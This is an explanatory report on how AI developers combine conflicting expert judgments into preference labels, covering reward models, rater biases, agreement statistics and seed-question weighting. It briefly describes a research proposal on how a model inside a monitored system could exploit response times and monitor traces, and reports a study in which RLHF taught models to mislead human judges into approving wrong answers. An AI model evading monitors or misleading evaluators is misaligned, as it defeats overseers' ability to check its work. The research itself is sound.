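# Pooling the judgments of a few experts to label AI outputs that ordinary raters cannot assess

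## Preference labels when few people can judge the answer

A preference label records which of two language model outputs a judge thinks is better. AI developers collect these labels in large numbers and train their models on them, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Almost anyone can say which of two birthday poems is nicer, but only a few specialists can tell which of two research proposals, treatment plans or engineering designs is better, and they often disagree. The developer must then combine their conflicting opinions into one label. Risk analysts have faced much the same problem for decades, and their formal procedures for eliciting and combining expert opinion are called structured expert judgment.

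In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers in the field to score them. One proposal concerned AI control, the study of safeguards meant to hold even when a model tries to get around them. People who test these safeguards give the attacking team a written description of the defences, but a model running inside the system can also observe things like response times and traces left by the monitor. The proposal was to build a monitored coding environment and measure how much those observations help an attacker. To decide whether that is a better use of a few months than a rival proposal on the same question, a judge needs to know what earlier control experiments found, whether the information leaks are realistic and whether someone has already run the test. Baig and colleagues recruited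 ten people with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and even they sometimes had to rate proposals outside their own specialty.

### From a choice to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers usually collect labels. A rater sees a request and two answers and marks which answer is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. Developers then commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. Baig and colleagues instead derived preferences from scores. Each researcher gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and the proposal with the higher score counted as the preferred one. With either method the label is relative, so the preferred answer may still be wrong.

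No set of labels covers more than a sliver of what a model might write, so developers train a second model to predict them. This reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number for a request and an answer. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the labels. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B has the score r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

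P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the training labels as probable as possible. For each pair, Lambert gives the penalty as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label in favour of A and 1.31 for a label in favour of B. The size of the change to the scores is proportional to the probability the model had given to the answer the judge rejected, which is 0.27 if the judge chose A and 0.73 if the judge chose B. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore moves the scores almost three times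 as far in this example as one that confirms it. The larger change is useful when the surprising label is right, but a confused judge's error moves the scores just as far.

The formula has no term for which answer is actually better. If 60 of 100 judges choose A, the best-fitting score difference is ln(60/40), about 0.41, whether or not A is better. The reward model learns what judges tend to choose and combines all their possible reasons into one score. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities combined in that score. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model, but they learn from the same labels and so learn the same mistakes.

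### What raters reward when they cannot check

An ordinary rater, meaning a trained annotator without specialist knowledge of the subject, has to judge these answers by whatever features they can assess. Much of the public data on which features sway people comes from arenas, websites where volunteers compare two anonymous answers and vote. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After they allowed for which model wrote each answer and for other features of the text, an answer with more bold type (by one standard deviation) had 11% higher odds of winning, and a longer answer had 8% higher odds. The effect on a single vote is small, since 11% higher odds turn an even contest into 52.6% against 47.4%. But these effects add up across the arena, and 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places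 when the researchers adjusted the ranking for presentation. This does not establish that the voters were wrong. A longer answer may simply be more complete, and the researchers' comparison with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted rankings measured capability better.

Citations are a stronger test because readers can check them. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzes votes on answers that cite sources. Citations that supported the claim next to them raised an answer's chances of winning (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised them nearly as much (0.27), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. This pattern suggests that few voters followed the links. Tone also misleads raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertively a model wrote and found that assertiveness distorted raters' judgments of errors. It also found that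 overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes.

Training can then teach a model to exploit these weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a text or solved a programming problem, then compared their verdicts with known answers. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and by 18.3% on the programs. For the question-answering test, Wen and colleagues had trained with a reward based on Chatbot Arena, which collects the kind of votes described above.

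Some of the difficulty in judging answers comes from a shortage of time, which a developer can fix without hiring specialists. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators with checking tools matched the ground truth on long factual answers more often than human annotators did, and the researchers suspect that time limits and fatigue made the humans less accurate. But looking things up helps only when the answer can be found that way, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) contains a case where it would not help. Reward models scored a broad, vague survey of a technical topic above an answer with specific details, while the human majority preferred the specific one. The researchers used crowd workers for their other comparisons but labelled the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions often required knowledge of the field.

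Expertise seems to make people check answers, but it does not reliably stop them from preferring long ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, collected votes on answers to questions about scientific literature, starting with 102 researchers as voters, and removed bold type and bullet points before anyone voted. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons. Length had no significant effect, and extra citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, whereas Search Arena users favoured answers with more citations. In a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, the experts marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list, but length had a large effect.

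Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared experts who judged answers inside their own specialty with experts who judged answers close to it. When a model judge (a language model used in place of a human) disagreed with them, both groups kept their own answer about equally often, in 15–17% of cases. But experts working just outside their specialty deferred to the model significantly more often, while those working inside it tended to call the difference a matter of opinion.

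Mathematics largely avoids these problems. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so confident wording and bold type don't affect the result. A developer can then produce labels without a judge. As Lambert notes, the correct solution becomes the chosen answer and the incorrect one the rejected answer. Software with good tests comes close to this. But a proof checker establishes only that a theorem follows from its premises. Someone still has to judge whether the theorem was worth proving, which is what Baig and colleagues asked their ten researchers.

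### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

Without a way to check answers, developers rely on measures of the judges, which are easy to confuse. Agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same label. Accuracy is the share on which a judge's label matches the truth. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often they are right. An expert who says "80% sure" about each of fifty pairs is well calibrated if about forty of those choices are right.

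High agreement between judges does not guarantee that they are accurate. Suppose two judges label 100 pairs, each with one better answer, and agree on 90. They are both right or both wrong on those 90, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 10, so their average accuracy can be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Two judges who always pick the longer answer agree perfectly, whether or not it is better. Low agreement is more informative because it limits how accurate the judges can be on average. If they agree on only 60 pairs in 100, their average accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Agreement can also be higher with less expert judges. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the model judge agreed more with the experts working outside their specialty than with the deep experts, so a developer who hired by agreement with the model would have hired the less expert group.

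Calibration also differs from accuracy. An expert who is right on 90% of pairs but always reports 60% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated. If the first answer is better in half the pairs, an expert who always gives it a 50% chance of being better is perfectly calibrated, but provides no information about which answer to prefer. Methods for scoring experts therefore also give credit for informative answers, which commit to one option over the other.

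Measuring accuracy or calibration requires correct answers to compare with, and nobody has them for research proposals. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this, and they use human judgment in place of the truth and agreement as their main metric. Their 77% estimate of expert researchers' "accuracy" is the rate at which other researchers' scores agreed in direction with the experts' labels. They also asked each researcher to report weak, medium or strong confidence. These ratings are not probabilities, and even probabilities could not be checked for calibration without known outcomes.

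### Three readings of the rater's job

Whether a label can be correct depends partly on what the developer wants from it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labels: extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension reading, raters stand in for the designers, who would label everything themselves if they had the time. OpenAI used raters this way for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. A designer who disagrees with such a rater can overrule the label.

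Under the evidence reading, a label is testimony about a fact that doesn't depend on what the designers think. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the right dose of a medication. The developer should look for people who know the answer, and change course when they disagree with the developer.

Authority is a different relation, in which the raters decide and their labels count because they are a random or representative sample of the public. Coyne includes here the question of whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he argues that the public should have a say in whether a widely used machine takes a stance on it.

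Performance weighting, which gives experts more influence the higher they score on questions with known answers, belongs to the evidence reading. It assumes that there is a fact to find, that some experts are better at finding it, and that those who did well on old questions will do well on new ones. A developer working under the extension reading can run a similar-looking test with the designers' own labels as the answer key, but a high score then shows only that a rater imitates the designers well. The test does not apply under the authority reading, because that reading treats experts' judgments like citizens' votes, which are not weighted by test scores.

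Experts who judge research proposals disagree about both facts and values. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers discussing disagreements in pairs and used a language model to sort the reasons. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 23% the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. So about half of the disagreement was over matters on which somebody could in principle be wrong, and better selection or weighting of experts might help there, although answers about future AI systems may come too late to score anyone. Another 21% arose because researchers valued or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently. The rest came from unclear texts, unclear instructions and miscellaneous causes. A record of past accuracy cannot settle how much novelty is worth,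 so someone has to decide whose weights count, perhaps the organisation that pays for the research or a panel it appoints. Coyne advises developers to ask about each quality separately and handle each under the reading that fits it. For proposals, that would mean one question about whether the experiment will work and another about whether it matters.

When people disagree over values, a label that picks a single winner ignores the disagreement and favors one side. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Malaysia. Asked when the country became independent, one person may accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The paper's measurements are less persuasive than this example. Twenty participants judged answers to 107 prompts, three people to a prompt, and on 79%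 of prompts at least two of the three answers won majority approval. But participants approved 65% of all the answers they saw, and random, independent approvals at that rate would give a figure of about 80%, so the result mostly shows how lenient the participants were.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters, like people answering opinion surveys, often give an answer without holding any view, so some labels express neither knowledge nor values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Consistency alone cannot show that the new verdicts are better, but a change this large means that a developer who filters raters, even as routine cleaning, changes what the model learns to treat as harmful.

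### Where structured expert judgment comes from

Structured expert judgment belongs to the evidence reading. It developed in risk analysis, in fields such as nuclear safety and aerospace, where engineers needed probabilities for failures too rare to count. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, trace its mathematics to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who in 1961 proposed an "opinion pool", a weighted average of experts' probability distributions, and to Roger Cooke, whose Classical Model of 1988 and 1991 sets the weights by testing the experts. The Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds, is about as old as Stone's pool. These tools suit high-stakes decisions that cannot wait for better data, when only a few people have the experience to make up for its absence. McAndrew and colleagues note that statistical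 models typically beat human intuition when data are plentiful, and that a simple average over a large crowd of novices can rival the experts, but neither option is available to someone choosing between two research proposals. The fit with risk analysis is still imperfect, because later measurements may confirm or refute an engineer's estimate of a failure rate, whereas a judge of proposals gives a choice, and the losing proposal is usually never carried out.

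## How far experts disagree about model outputs

A developer who cannot check an expert's label can at least ask a second expert and count how often the two agree. In published studies, agreement ranges from about 61% for conference papers to about 84% for short medical answers. However, the experts did quite different tasks, and some of the gaps between the figures come from how researchers calculated them.

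### What each group of experts did

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) came closest to ordinary preference labelling. For each of a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, a professional produced finished work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared it with a model's work, with both unlabelled. On 220 tasks, two graders who saw the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. The researchers also took comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost and asked other professionals how bad the model's work was. In 23% of these ratings, the new grader thought the model's work was better than the human's.

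The rate was almost the same, 71.4%, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which collected preferences between long research reports written by AI. Three annotators read each of 5,651 pairs and had to choose the better report. All sixteen annotators held at least a master's degree. The researchers screened them for critical reading rather than subject knowledge, but annotators could return pairs outside their expertise. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, so the annotators mostly compared reports of similar quality.

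Physicians agreed more often about short clinical answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues had ten physicians mark five language models' answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers on average. The physicians had a reference answer and could abstain if they lacked the expertise.

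A larger set of medical judgments comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations. Physicians judged whether a model's answer met a written criterion, for example about emergency referrals or expressing uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Neither this dataset nor Philipp and colleagues', which records whether an answer was correct, contains preferences between two answers.

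Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists, each of whom judged research ideas that language models had derived from the scientist's own paper. Because each scientist rated a different set of ideas, the ratings cannot be used to measure how often two experts would agree. Bao and colleagues instead looked at peer reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, which were human work rather than model outputs. If the first-listed reviewer of paper X gave a higher score than the first-listed reviewer of paper Y, they counted a preference for X and checked whether the scores from another pair of reviewers, such as the second-listed ones, also favored X. The two pairs agreed in 61% of cases, excluding ties. Each comparison involves up to four reviewers, and one harsh reviewer can reverse the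 result, so two people who had each read both papers would probably agree more often.

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took spreadsheets in which different professional analysts had valued the same company, and graded each one as if another were the answer key. Across 108 such comparisons, the median spreadsheet matched on only a third of the quantities checked. The analysts sometimes worked from different years' accounts, but the median was the same among spreadsheets based on the same year. In that group, no two analysts came within 10% of each other on the share price. Because the analysts were producing valuations rather than judging them, the study does not measure how often they would agree on which of two valuations is better.

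In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues asked ten chemists to rate 148 key steps in the synthesis of complex molecules. Some steps came from published work and others from a system built on a language model. The panel slightly preferred the published steps for strategic value, but the standard deviation of the chemists' individual results was about one and a half times the size of that preference. Some of that spread is chance, because each chemist gave only about 100 ratings. Still, one of the three participating research groups clearly preferred the published steps and the other two hardly did, so a developer who had hired from a single laboratory could have reached a different conclusion.

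### Percentages, kappa and alpha

A raw percentage can look high simply because one label is common. HealthBench physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two physicians who marked 77% of cases as met at random, without reading anything, would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

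kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Physicians in HealthBench agreed 77.5% of the time, and chance agreement was about 64.6%, which gives a kappa of roughly (0.775 − 0.646) / 0.354, or 0.36. Lv and colleagues' annotators chose between two reports in random order, so chance agreement was 50%, and their 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.43. The physicians agreed more often than the annotators, but their agreement was less of an improvement on chance.

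Kappa is also distorted, because it depends on how common each label is. Philipp and colleagues' physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, yet kappa was lower for the smaller model, at 0.62 against 0.66. Only 13.6% of the smaller model's answers were correct. Two physicians who each accepted 13.6% of its answers at random would agree about 76% of the time, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. The percentage is the better measure of how many labels would change with a different physician. Kappa is more useful for finding out whether the physicians could tell that model's good answers from its bad ones.

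GDPval's half credit for ties also raises the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who picked win, tie or loss at random with equal probability would score 56% by its formula, rather than 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues considered the standard chance-corrected measures a poor fit for their three-way scores and did not report one.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that judges show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

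alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha works with any number of judges, with missing ratings and with graded scales. On yes-or-no labels it is usually close to kappa. For the correctness labels in Philipp and colleagues' study, alpha averaged 0.60 and kappa 0.61. On a graded scale, the researcher must also decide how heavily to weight small disagreements. The same physicians rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and Philipp and colleagues weighted a disagreement between easy and hard four times as heavily as one between neighbouring grades. Alpha for difficulty was only 0.21.

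Alpha on scores can also be low when judges agree on preferences. Suppose one judge gives three proposals 3, 4 and 5, and another gives the same proposals 1, 2 and 3. With squared distances, alpha is exactly 0, because the judges' scores for the same proposal differ as much as two scores picked at random from all six. But both judges rank the proposals in the same order, so they would produce the same preference label for every pair. A low alpha on a five-point scale therefore doesn't imply that preference labels will be poor, and a developer should calculate agreement on the labels that will be used in training.

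### From agreement to accuracy

Developers ultimately want to know how often an expert is right. Agreement gives an estimate under two strong assumptions: both judges have the same accuracy p, and one judge's errors say nothing about the other's. With two options, the judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a stands for the agreement rate, rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)², and therefore

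p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The equation has a second solution below 50%, because two judges who are usually wrong also agree often. If experts are right more than half the time, 71% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time, and 61% agreement implies about 73%.

| Experts and task | Agreement | Kappa | Implied accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians marking exam answers | 84.1% | 0.61 | 91% |
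| Physicians applying HealthBench criteria | 77.5% | about 0.36 | 87% |
| Annotators choosing between research reports | 71.4% | 0.43 | 83% |
| Professionals comparing work products (GDPval) | 71% | not reported | 82% |
| Peer reviewers ranking submissions | 61% | not reported | 73% |

The GDPval row is approximate because of the ties, and the peer review row is probably too low because different people reviewed each paper.

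Two judges with unequal skill can produce the same agreement rate as two equally skilled ones. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes 2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Agreement of 71% then fits two judges who are each right 82% of the time, or one who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 73% of the time. A developer cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether weighting would help, or which expert deserves more weight.

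The rate at which two experts agree also doesn't limit what a panel or a model can achieve. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, but each label is the majority vote of three annotators. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs and two of the three agreed on the rest, so an annotator matched the final label about 86% of the time, counting their own vote. If errors were independent and each annotator were right 83% of the time, the majority would be right on 92% of pairs, and a model that always picked the better report would match the majority label on those 92%.

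### When experts make the same mistakes

Experts in the same field read the same literature and learn the same rules of thumb, so their errors are rarely independent. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 pairs, the worse answer has some feature that fools everyone, such as an impressive but irrelevant calculation. Two judges would agree on all 20 and be wrong each time. To agree on 71 pairs overall, they would need to agree on only 51 of the other 80, which they would do if each were independently right on 76% of them. Each judge's overall accuracy would then be 61%, rather than the 82% that the same agreement would imply if all their errors were independent.

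More generally, let ρ be the correlation between the two judges' errors, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for judges who always go wrong together. The formula becomes

agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

If two experts agree on 71% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the implied accuracy of each expert falls to 71%. At a correlation of 0.42, it falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. For peer reviewers, who agree 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22 is enough to lower the implied accuracy to 50%.

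In several of these studies, the experts shared something that could raise their agreement without making them more accurate. Philipp and colleagues showed every physician the same reference answer, and a mistake in it could mislead all of them. Lv and colleagues trained their annotators on 20 practice pairs and admitted only those who matched the researchers' verdicts at least 80% of the time. They also told the annotators which quality to put first when two conflicted. In GDPval, graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders with the same attitude to AI might then agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

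Personal taste can also affect how far experts agree. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt an idea the more it resembled their own published work. Scientists from the same school of thought would then tend to agree more often than scientists from rival schools. A developer who recruits through one expert's contacts may get high agreement simply because the recruits share a school of thought.

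Philipp and colleagues' results offer a rare test of whether physicians err independently. If every physician erred independently on 9% of answers, the majority of nine would almost never be wrong, and a tenth physician would match it about 91% of the time. When the researchers held out each physician in turn, the average match was 88.3% (95% confidence interval 86.7% to 89.8%). Differences in skill cannot explain the shortfall, since they would push the match above 91%. More likely, many physicians misjudge the same difficult answers, while almost all of them judge the rest correctly. Even 88.3% may overstate the physicians' accuracy, because the majority can also be wrong on the difficult answers.

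### Where HealthBench physicians disagree

HealthBench is large enough to show whether disagreement comes mainly from the physicians, the criteria or the individual cases. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. A case in their analysis is one model answer in one conversation, judged on one of 34 criteria, and 94% of the 29,511 cases had exactly two graders. They treated each label as an overall average, plus an adjustment for the physician, plus an adjustment for the criterion, plus a remainder. They then measured how much of the variance in the labels each part explained:

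| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

These variances mean that a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks a criterion as met about 7 percentage points more often. Physicians mark a criterion one standard deviation easier than average as met about 17 points more often.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as pattern noise, a physician's particular reaction to a particular case, and occasion noise, variation from one moment to the next. But their model has no term for the answer itself, so the remainder also includes differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that fail it. It would be large even if physicians agreed on every case. We can use the 22.5% dispute rate to roughly separate disagreement from these differences between answers. With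 two physicians per case, disagreement contributes half the dispute rate to the variance, which is about 0.11 of the total of 0.18, or around 60%. A little over a quarter of the remainder consists of differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

A second analysis avoids this problem by predicting whether the physicians split on a case, regardless of which label they gave. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they split. Some criteria are much harder for models to meet than others, but physicians disagree about all of them to a fairly similar degree. The medical specialty of the question also made little difference, since none of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disputes from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed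 case, their predictor ranked the disputed one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictors that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. A developer therefore could not use these methods to identify in advance which cases need a third physician.

Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians had separately tagged many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Graders disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that more information from the user would not have settled the question (odds ratio 1.01).

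Real medical ambiguity had no effect on how often the graders disagreed, possibly because they were not choosing a treatment. Two physicians can disagree about the best drug and still agree that an answer described the evidence as mixed. Physicians choosing between two treatment plans might well disagree more often in ambiguous cases, so the result may not carry over to preference labels.

The uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disputes, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better scenarios would leave most disagreement in place. But that percentage understates the practical effect. Graders split on about 19% of cases in the tagged set. If supplying the missing context brought the incomplete conversations down to the 13.2% rate, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, removing almost a third of the disputes. This estimate is optimistic, because nobody has run the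 experiment and incomplete conversations may differ from complete ones in other ways. Still, adding a patient's age or medication list to a question is cheap compared with hiring more physicians.

No one knows how much of the remaining disagreement could be removed. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot distinguish a stable difference of opinion from a passing lapse. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline condition, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are equally inconsistent about chatbot answers, much of what looks like disagreement between experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency, and averaging several judgments would reduce it.

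### Leniency and skill

The 2.4% for physician identity measures only leniency, meaning how often a physician marks criteria as met. Suppose that 77 of 100 answers truly meet a criterion. One physician labels all 100 correctly and marks 77 as met. Another rejects ten good answers and accepts ten bad ones, and also marks 77 as met. The model gives both the same adjustment, although the second physician is right only 80% of the time. The second physician's mistakes end up in the remainder, mixed with everything else. The low percentage therefore does not show that it hardly matters which physician gives the label, or that weighting physicians unequally would be pointless.

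Removing unusually harsh or lenient graders barely reduced disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas deleted the votes of seven physicians with outlying grading patterns, the dispute rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Filtering out such graders is easy, but developers should not expect it to improve medical labels much.

Leniency matters even less for preference labels, because a harsh judge who scores both answers one point lower still prefers the same one. Leniency becomes a problem when the two scores come from different people, as they usually do in Bao and colleagues' peer review comparison, or when a developer pools raw scores from judges who saw different items.

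HealthBench provides only weak evidence on whether specialists judge better within their own field. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians who graded inside their specialty were no more or less likely to be in a dispute than those who graded outside it. However, they had to guess each physician's specialty from the physician's cases, and they warn that this guess may be too rough to reveal a real effect. A dispute also does not show which physician was wrong.

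Finance provides a clearer example of experts who disagree widely but still differ in skill. Lu and colleagues asked 55 people to build valuation models. They scored the models partly with mechanical checks, such as whether the balance sheet balanced, and partly against the range of values that professionals use. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 points, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The test measured how well people build valuations, which may differ from how well they judge other people's. But the results show that differences in skill can be large enough for weighting to matter, even when experts don't agree on the right number.

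### When experts agree

Experts agree more when they can check what they are judging. In Lv and colleagues' study, agreement (kappa) was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Lu and colleagues found larger differences within a single spreadsheet. Analysts' figures matched within the usual tolerance 66% of the time for the risk-free interest rate, which they can mostly look up in market data, and 47% of the time for next year's revenue. They matched only 13% of the time for the overall cost of capital, which combines several judgments about the company. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study also agreed much more on whether an answer was correct than on how hard the question was.

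Rewriting the criteria does not necessarily make a judgment easier to check. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the wording of HealthBench's criteria as factual, procedural or value-laden. Value-laden wording was associated with more disputes, but value-laden wording, criterion length and answer length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. The three models often disagreed about which wording was value-laden, so the study may have missed part of the effect.

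Experts also agree more when the outputs they compare differ greatly in quality. In GDPval, graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work they could easily tell from a professional's. GPT-4o, an older model, had a win rate of only 12.5% against the professionals. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. For GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39%, the same calculation gives only 52%. GDPval's 71% agreement rate therefore depends on which models the researchers tested in 2025, and the same professionals might agree more or less often about today's models.

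Medical experts also disagree more about borderline cases than clear ones. According to figures that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists matched the reference diagnosis on 75% of all breast biopsies but only 48% of those with atypia. In HealthBench, physicians split far more often over answers of middling quality than over clearly good or bad ones. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers measured quality. They used the share of physicians who passed an answer, so an answer could only score near the middle if physicians split. When the researchers estimated quality without the case in question, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

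Pairs of good research proposals usually have neither advantage. The AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study initially agreed only 53% of the time. A developer could raise that rate by pairing strong proposals with obviously weak ones, but a reward model would learn little from labels that almost anyone could supply. Lv and colleagues discarded their weaker reports for this reason and accepted lower agreement on the closer comparisons that resulted.

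## Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

Unlike the agreement rate between two experts, seed questions can show which of them is right more often. Seed questions come from the experts' own field and have answers that the organisers know or will soon learn, but the experts do not know. The best-known method for turning the experts' answers into weights is Roger Cooke's Classical Model. It deals with uncertain quantities, such as future office rents or the sea-level rise from melting ice, and almost all the evidence about it comes from quantities rather than choices between two options.

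A good seed question resembles the question the organisers want answered. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, give the example of a substance's toxicity to humans. Nobody measures this, but measurements exist for other species, and an expert's answers about those species may be relevant. Cooke and Goossens also cite studies in which experts' scores on general-knowledge (almanac) questions did not predict how well they did in their own field. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, add that seed questions should have the same format as the real ones and preferably concern the future. A panel that meets in November could predict vaccination rates that the World Health Organization will publish in December, so nobody can look up the answers.

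### The calibration score

For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. The three numbers divide the range into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Once the true values are known, the analyst counts how many fell into each interval and divides the counts by the number of seed questions, N. This gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The gap between the observed shares and the stated probabilities is

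I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The gap is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. For a perfectly calibrated expert with many independent questions, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value from that curve, or the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

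calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s, p))

Suppose expert A answers ten seed questions and the true values fall into the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The terms of the sum are 0.069, −0.047, −0.047 and 0.069, which add up to 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and the p-value is 0.83. A p-value of 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because the ideal counts of 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 are not whole numbers.

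Expert B is overconfident and has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten true values fall outside B's 90% intervals. The sum is 0.751. Multiplying it by 20 gives 15.0, and the p-value is 0.0018.

The score drops quickly between these two cases. Counts of 2, 4, 3 and 1, which include one more miss than A's, give 0.31, and counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 give 0.10. The score also penalises intervals that are too wide, so an expert whose ten intervals all contain the truth, with five true values on each side of the median, gets only 0.55.

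The method can penalize an expert for giving exactly the right median. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same 90% intervals for ten questions and differed only in four medians. One expert's four medians were exactly right, but the method counts a true value that equals the median as falling below it. That expert's counts became 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores that are both above about 0.05. They also show that the chi-squared curve is a poor approximation with only ten questions.

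### From scores to weights

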